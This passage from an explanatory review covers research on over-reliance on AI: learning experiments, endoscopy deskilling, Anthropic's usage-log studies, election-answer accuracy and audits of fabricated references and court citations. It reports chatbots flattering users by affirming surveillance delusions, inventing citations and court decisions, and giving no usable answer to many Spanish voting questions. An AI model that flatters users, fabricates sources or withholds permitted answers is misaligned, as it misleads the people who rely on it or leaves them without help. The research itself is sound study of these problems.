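| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
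| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the control group, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent. People could therefore still learn while having the AI write code, if they also asked it for explanations. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

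These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own styles. Someone who already understands similar libraries can ask better questions and will probably do better on the quiz anyway. The study took about an hour, and participants didn't need to know Trio for a job afterwards.

### Trying less hard

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure effort separately. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. An assistant based on GPT-5 was available for the first 10 to 15 minutes and was then removed without warning. Everyone then had three more problems to do and could skip any of them. Pay didn't depend on the number of right answers.

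| | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss of skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the early problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems in the second experiment could be due to chance.

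These adults could already do simple fractions and would not have forgotten how in 15 minutes. Part of the result came from people skipping problems. On the problems people attempted, the gaps between the groups were about 12, 4 and 7 points. The control group had also just done more unaided practice, and some of the AI group may have been annoyed to lose the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow. They tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

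In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the control group, who had also worked unaided. So the people who chose each way of using the AI probably differed in ability or motivation to begin with, even though their scores on the short pretest were similar. That difference, rather than the hints, may explain why the people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

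*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or in the traditional way. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 points lower, which suggests that they had learned less or forgotten more. A bad mood is less likely to explain a loss that lasts for weeks.

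### The essay-writing brain study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this subject but one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who gave up ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

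Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise serious problems in a comment on the study. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining clearly how they corrected for the number of tests, and they described one quoting result in opposite ways in two parts of the paper. Weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. Stanković and colleagues conclude that the results seem to show differences in attention more than in the ability to learn.

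The quoting result, too, has a simpler explanation than a decline in writing ability. People remember their own sentences better than sentences a chatbot wrote for them. The search engine group quoted their essays as well as the group with no tools did, which counts against the idea that all outside help does damage. In the fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time in the study, and there was no comparison group with the same experience of the topics. On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers describe the findings as preliminary. The study shows that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but it is not evidence of lasting harm to the brain.

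### When people learn more with AI

A ban on chatbots would also deprive learners of gains that several experiments have found. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 210 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write about it. Students allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 0.27 higher about a week later. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. Only 16 per cent used AI to draft their answers, while 44 per cent asked it to explain difficult ideas. The students with AI also broke the rules of the test more often, which may have inflated their scores.

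Systems designed for teaching have also produced gains. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* reports on a study of fewer than 200 students, who learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from their usual class. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. Only ChatGPT's hints produced a significant gain over no help, although they were not significantly better than the tutors' hints. Fan describes a trial of 968 people in which learners practised replying to others with empathy. They wrote the replies themselves and the AI commented on them. The learners improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

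Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also report benefits on average. Fan cites one that puts the gain from ChatGPT at 0.7 standard deviations, and a later one in mathematics education that puts it at 0.42, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. The mathematics review found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. These averages can also mislead if they include work students did while still using the AI, a measure by which the plain chatbot in Turkey was a success. Reviews that separate results with the AI from results without it find a short-term boost and uncertain benefits afterwards.

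*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between older and newer models, or between short and long courses of use. How people use the AI seems to matter more. Harm appears mostly when the AI supplies answers, and gains appear mostly when it explains, gives hints or comments on the learner's own attempt. But only a few trials have randomly assigned the kind of help, so this is a well-supported guess.

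### Did endoscopists lose their skill?

Most people in these experiments were learners. Evidence that experts lose a skill they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period.

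The AI was an image detector that marks possible growths on the video, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. The study was also observational. It compared two periods, with no parallel group of doctors who never had the AI, and this leaves several other explanations:

- Detection may have been falling already, or may vary with the season.
- The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment, but researchers can only adjust for differences they have recorded.
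- The doctors may have searched less carefully on days without the AI because they had got used to its help. That would be an effect of the AI, but a change of habit is easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI to detect polyps (growths on the bowel wall). The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

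| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because the doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń measured their unaided work.

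Other explanations could reconcile the two studies. The AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss. The two studies' margins of error also overlap, so a modest decline is compatible with both. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection also held up, though extra practice could have hidden a loss there too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but it included only six endoscopists.

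Deskilling among endoscopists is therefore possible but unproven. A hospital that withheld the AI to protect its doctors' skills would find fewer polyps in the meantime. In the Norwegian figures, inexperienced doctors found a sizeable polyp in about 76 more patients per thousand when they had the AI.

### The calculator argument

People have used tools in place of their own skills before. Someone who always uses a calculator may get worse at long division, but this seldom matters, so anyone worried about chatbots needs to explain why they would be different.

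A lost skill matters for over-trust only if people need it to notice the tool's errors. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and a rough estimate is enough to catch a mistyped number. A chatbot is more like an autopilot. Bastani and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed.

Shen and Tamkin apply this test to programming. Remembering the exact syntax of a command matters less and less, because an AI or a web search can supply it. But people who supervise AI-written code need to read it, understand the ideas behind it and find its errors. The AI group fell furthest behind on the last of these skills, debugging.

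Losing even part of the ability to spot wrong answers can make checking do more harm than good. Anna rejected 8 of 10 wrong answers and 2 of 90 right ones. Suppose her chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time and her own answers are right 45.8 per cent of the time, as in the theory section. Her checking then adds about 7 right answers per 1,000. If she lost half her ability to spot wrong answers and nothing else changed, her checking would instead reduce the number of right answers by about 2 per 1,000. She would then do better to accept everything, which would give her even less practice.

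The calculator argument is stronger for people who were never good at checking. If their corrections already do more harm than good, they can lose the skill without getting worse results, as long as they defer to the AI. The argument also holds where something other than the user's judgement catches the errors. A crash shows that a program is faulty, and a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody has read, though someone still has to check that the program or theorem is the one they wanted.

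Liu, Christian and colleagues add that a skill may be worth learning in childhood even if a machine can perform it, because other skills build on it. A pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, and so may not be able to spot a chatbot's mistake in a subject that uses algebra.

These studies measured what people could do alone but did not test how well they would catch an AI's errors. Researchers could test this by teaching a subject to two groups, one with a chatbot and one without. Some weeks later, they would give both groups a chatbot whose answers included a few planted mistakes and compare how often each group rejected wrong answers and right ones.

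## What usage logs and surveys show

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and often planted the errors. Chatbot companies keep usage logs, which record what people ask when they use chatbots for their own purposes. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, but they rarely show what people did after the chat. Researchers can use surveys to ask what happened next, though people can report only the reliance they noticed.

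### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, Claude models did the reading. One filtered out conversations that could hardly matter, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion. Anthropic illustrates them with someone who is deciding whether to quit her job:

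- **Reality distortion** leaves her with false beliefs. Claude might wrongly convince her that she is unsuited to other work.
- **Value judgement distortion** replaces her values with others. She might start to care more about salary and job titles than about the creative work she actually values.
- **Action distortion** leads her to act against her values. She might send a cover letter that Claude wrote, although it doesn't express her real reasons for applying.

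The researchers could seldom see whether a conversation had done any of this, so they mainly rated its potential to. They counted actual harm only when the conversation showed signs of it. For example, some users wrote that they had ended a relationship because of a belief Claude had confirmed, and others regretted sending a message it had drafted.

A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 770 conversations in every million. The table converts the other rates in the same way.

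| | Severe potential | Severe potential, per million | Signs of actual harm, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 770 | 480 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 480 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 170 | 180 |

The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, which were much more common than severe ones, so action distortion has more conversations with signs of harm than conversations rated severe. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 10 per cent showed signs of harm for reality distortion and 2 per cent for action distortion. The true shares are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

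These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The counts are inexact. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that measure treats a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if Claude wrongly rated 5 per cent of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the cases rated severe. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

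Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, and seldom from facts that Claude had invented. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Many then built more elaborate theories on its replies. These users supplied the wrong answer themselves and asked the chatbot to judge it, whereas in Shaw and Nave's puzzles the chatbot supplied it. A follow rate can't measure this kind of over-trust, because the users already held the belief that the chatbot endorsed.

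### Why personal conversations stand out

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5 per cent both for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations. In the personal conversations, users asked questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and they rarely challenged the reply.

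The rating scheme for action distortion treats help with technical tasks as harmless, so it would not count a programmer who accepted faulty code without reading it. The low rate for software therefore doesn't show that programmers are more careful. The study mostly covers decisions that depend on a person's values, which experimenters have tended to avoid because they can't mark the answers right or wrong.

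The study also doesn't show that people should stop asking chatbots for personal advice. Sharma and colleagues note that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and they did not count people whom Claude had helped or who had ignored good advice. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and some of these people had nobody else to ask. However, the researchers cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

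### A rise with several possible causes

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

Personal topics became more common in the sample, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles with a chatbot.

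Better models could have produced the rise without any change in how people used them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have the potential for distortion and 400 are complaints about simple failures, such as broken code. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share with the potential for distortion rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that people defer more than they used to.

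### People liked the conversations that could mislead them

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Users who seemed to have acted on Claude's words or moral judgements and regretted it gave below-average ratings. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them gave above-average ratings, possibly because they didn't know they had been misled.

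The ratings suggest that a company could make the problem worse by training its chatbot to please users, but they don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message. The researchers tested the effect of such training with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are expected to like them. They sampled 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distortion. Picking the replies with the best scores barely changed how common distortion was. This preference model also rewarded honesty, so training on raw approval ratings would be more dangerous.

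### Do people check?

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs that users checked Claude's work in 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. Users checked a fact in 8.7 per cent of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 per cent. They did each less often when Claude had produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool.

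| What the user did | Claude produced a document, code or tool | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

These users had given Claude more detailed instructions at the start, so they weren't simply careless. A polished document may look as if it needs no checking. But users can also check work outside the conversation, by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague, and the log wouldn't record it. Facts may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the layout of an app.

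ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* soon misreported the study, presenting a fall of 3.1 percentage points as a total of 3.1 per cent. The correct figure was 13 per cent of conversations, not users.

Anthropic recommends longer conversations because users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9 per cent of the conversations in which they refined its work and in only 3.2 per cent of the others. The advice may be sound, but this comparison supports it only weakly. Someone who sends 20 messages has more chances to ask a sceptical question than someone who sends three, and harder tasks probably lead to both more messages and more questions.

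Low rates of checking are also not necessarily a mistake. A person who asks for birthday party ideas has little to verify, and the break-even formula in the theory section shows that checking a very accurate system can make results worse. Researchers can't tell from the log whether people checked the right things, because it doesn't record which answers were wrong or which right answers people rejected.

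Interviews can reveal some of the checks that happen outside the chat. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, used an AI interviewer to question 129 people who had signed up for a course on using AI. About half (51 per cent) described checking Claude's work against something external, such as source documents, tests, a colleague or another AI. This is compatible with the 8.7 per cent from the logs, which cover ordinary conversations and include only the checks that users mentioned to Claude. The interviewees were also unusually keen on AI, and about two thirds of those who answered a question about how often they used it did so every day.

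Sixty-two interviewees named an obstacle to checking, most often not knowing enough about the subject. Anthropic had expected the most common complaint to be a lack of time. Some people without technical training had let Claude guide them through software projects and couldn't tell good code from bad. One interviewee watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge its advice about plants. Interviewees were also less confident in judging whether an answer was complete than whether it was correct.

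Eighteen people described an error they had missed at first. Half of them had since changed how they worked, for example by making Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation. Interviewees could not report the errors they never discovered.

Whether search engine users open the sources is a simpler measure of checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses March 2025 browsing data from 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked. Of their 68,879 unique Google searches, 18 per cent produced an AI summary.

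| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The comparison doesn't prove that people click less because the summary has answered their question, though that may be the reason. Google showed summaries for 53 per cent of searches with ten or more words and only 8 per cent of searches with one or two. Someone who types a whole question may be happy with a sentence, unlike someone who types the name of a shop because they want to visit its website. Pew also repeated the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so a few people may have seen something different in March.

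Even so, the 1 per cent figure casts doubt on links to accurate sources as a remedy. They had the best evidence of the changes to presentation tested in experiments, but most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened one. People searching for their own purposes seem to open them even less often, although some would have had no reason to doubt the summary.

### How accurate are everyday answers?

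Unchecked answers do more harm when more of them are wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good paid a consultancy, Dewey Digital, to ask seven AI services about voting and candidates. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters type. The nonprofit's founder presents the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

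In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were out of date or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. If voters acted on those misleading answers as often as Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice, about 47 of every 1,000 people who asked would be misled. This figure is only illustrative, because voters can also get the date from friends, posters and official letters.

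Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If each service answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 per cent. Someone who had learned to trust one chatbot about voting could therefore get many more wrong answers after switching to another.

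Anthropic disputes part of this result. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

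A chatbot can also fail people by not answering. Gardner reports that the services gave no usable answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. More cautious chatbots would give fewer wrong deadlines, but they could also leave more people without the correct deadline.

Error rates alone don't show how many people are affected. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were also recommending candidates. But according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude. About 0.51 per cent of conversations concerned elections or voting at all. These figures come from one week in September, and such questions probably became more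 common as the election approached.

A 2025 study of chatbots' answers about news, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found a much higher failure rate. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. That figure includes answers with missing or misleading sources, though news reports often present it as the share of answers that were wrong. Serious problems with sources affected 31 per cent of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20 per cent. A correct answer with a bad link is still a problem, because a careful reader would use the link to check it. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for their audience, and the models they tested are now old, so the 45 per cent is a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026.

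### What workers say about their own reliance

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and how much effort this had taken compared with doing the task without AI.

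In Lee and colleagues' survey, people reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own. This is consistent with the experiments in which trust was associated with over-reliance, but also with sensible behaviour, since people have less need to scrutinise a tool on tasks it does well. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the finished work was right. People who accept an answer without thinking may also not remember that there was anything to think about, so the survey probably missed some of this reliance.

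A larger 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said it had led them to make mistakes. KPMG, which helped to fund the survey, sells advice on managing AI. The 66 per cent is a share of employees, not of AI output, and it doesn't separate minor tasks from important ones.

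Colleagues may notice problems that authors miss. In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US office workers about "workslop", their word for AI-made work that looks good but lacks the substance to be useful. Forty per cent said they had received some in the previous month. This agrees with Chen and Stratton's finding that AI shifted effort to code reviewers, but the survey is much weaker evidence. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and the survey has no figure for how much useless work they received before chatbots existed. BetterUp also sells services that it could present as a remedy.

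## Audits of errors in published and filed work

Audits of finished documents, such as scientific papers and court filings, can find mistakes that the authors never noticed. Auditors mostly look for fabricated references, which are citations to papers or court cases that do not exist.

An author can usually check in a few minutes whether a cited work exists, so a fabricated reference in a published paper is good evidence that nobody checked it. Chatbots are a likely source of these references because they can produce a plausible title with real researchers' names and a recent year. Copilot similarly made up a plausible football match for West Midlands Police.

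The number that reach print depends on the chatbot as well as the author:

published fabrications = references people take from AI × share that the AI invents × share of inventions that nobody catches.

An audit can measure damage to the published record, but a rise or fall in the number of errors doesn't show whether people have become more careful. Suppose researchers take 1,000 references from a chatbot that fabricates 20 per cent of them, and they catch 90 per cent of the fabrications. Twenty fabricated references reach print. If a newer chatbot fabricates only 5 per cent and the researchers now catch 70 per cent of those, 15 reach print. The total falls by a quarter even though the share of fabrications that the researchers miss has tripled, from 10 to 30 per cent.

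### An estimate of 146,932 fabricated references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth was a 10 per cent sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal articles.

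The researchers narrowed down the suspicious references in four steps:

1. They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This left 4.9 per cent of references without a match.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33 per cent.
3. They corrected titles that their software had extracted badly and searched again, which left 1.54 per cent.
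4. They looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar, and accepted a title if they found the work itself or consistent citations to it in several papers.

Some of the references that failed all four steps were genuine, because the databases don't list every work and software garbles some titles. Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT to estimate how often genuine references go unmatched. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, and they counted only the later excess over that level as fabricated. For example, if 0.8 per cent of references had no match in 2022 and 1.1 per cent had none in 2025, they would attribute 0.3 per cent of the 2025 references to AI. The method estimates the total number of fabricated references in each collection but doesn't identify which ones are fake.

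| Collection | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers extended these trends to December and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. SSRN had the highest rate, but peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central accounted for almost two thirds of the August total. Zhao and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because they allowed for misspellings and looked only for titles that don't exist.

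The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level. If authors had started citing more obscure works for reasons unrelated to AI, the method would count some of those as fabricated. However, fabricated references were more common in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. This supports the idea that AI caused much of the rise, though an author who used a chatbot to polish an abstract may not have used it to find sources.

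### Who cites works that don't exist?

Most of the affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. This looks more like many authors accepting a few of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them than like a small group producing wholly fake papers. A small group would have raised the second share more than the first.

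Less experienced researchers were more likely to have fabricated references in their papers. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers each article's last author, who is often the most senior, had published before 2023. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62 per cent fewer than last authors on comparable papers. The difference was 73 per cent on SSRN and 27 per cent in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references.

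Newcomers know less of the literature, so an invented title is less likely to look wrong to them, and a small team has fewer people who might notice it. But both groups may also take more references from AI, and the audit can't separate these explanations. If they take three times as many and check them just as carefully as everyone else, they will publish three times as many fabricated references.

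The identifiable researchers named in invented references had 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also tended to name prominent researchers. If a chatbot suggested those references too, checking that every reference exists would not stop AI from narrowing the range of work that people cite, an effect that Peterson's theory predicts.

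Screening and peer review removed few of the fabrications. Moderators at arXiv use software to help assess submissions but don't systematically check references. The manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of fabricated references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained. This comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it probably understates how many fabrications journals keep out. Fabrication rates were clearly lower in the most prestigious tenth of journals and clearly higher in the least prestigious tenth, but showed no steady trend in between.

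### Why a second audit found far fewer

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) searched about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dating from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. They reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
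|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

By early 2026 there were 56.9 fabricated references for every 10,000 papers, up from about four in 2023. One paper in 277 had at least one, which works out to an average of 1.6 per affected paper.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the share of references that are fabricated is about 20 times as high as Topaz and colleagues'. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so this is about 13 in every 100,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 270 in every 100,000 for PubMed Central in August 2025.

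The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that links a reference to its entry in the PubMed database. These made up 77 per cent of the total. The rest were mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed doesn't list. An invented paper has no identifier of its own either, so the audit could detect one only if a person or software had given it the number of a different paper.

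The excluded references could account for the whole difference. If Zhao and colleagues' rate is right for all references in PubMed Central, about 1.1 per cent of the excluded ones would have to be fabricated. That is plausible, although nobody has checked. A reader's comment below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a materials science article, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

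Topaz and colleagues also had to be stricter because they were identifying individual references as fabricated. They ran each suspicious reference through several filters and searched four databases before calling it fabricated. Three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries and confirmed 91 per cent of the system's findings, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 references may have been genuine. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. Their list is more useful to editors who want to correct papers, but Zhao and colleagues' figure is probably a better guide to the size of the problem.

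Because the two methods have different weaknesses and both show a steep rise from 2024, the rise is much better established than the exact rate. AI is probably the main cause, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts) and changes in what PubMed Central includes may also have contributed.

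Neither audit measured how much the fabricated references mattered. A fabricated reference might support only a passing remark in an introduction, and removing it would leave the paper's results intact. But Topaz and colleagues found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Fabricated references were also 57 per cent more common in review articles than in other papers, and they are a more serious problem there because a review's conclusions depend on the papers it cites.

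### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, so a court filing can contain the same kind of error. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill. By 23 November it listed 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two thirds of the decisions listed in October came from the United States, where court records are easier to search.

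Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) finds that 64 per cent of his British entries involve such people and 18 per cent involve lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so their use of cheap AI tools is unsurprising. Without a chatbot, many of them would get no advice at all. Nobody records the cases in which a chatbot helped such a person make a good argument, or in which someone lost because they ignored its good advice. The database therefore can't show whether people without lawyers would do better to avoid chatbots.

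In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Some participants in Liu's experiment likewise took their doubts back to the chatbot that had misled them. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed the decisions.

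### Two cases from the Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, has cited invented cases in the High Court at least twice. The first time, it was acting for the Romanian authorities in the extradition of two people. Mr Justice Sweeting (2026) rejected their appeals on 8 July 2026 in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*.

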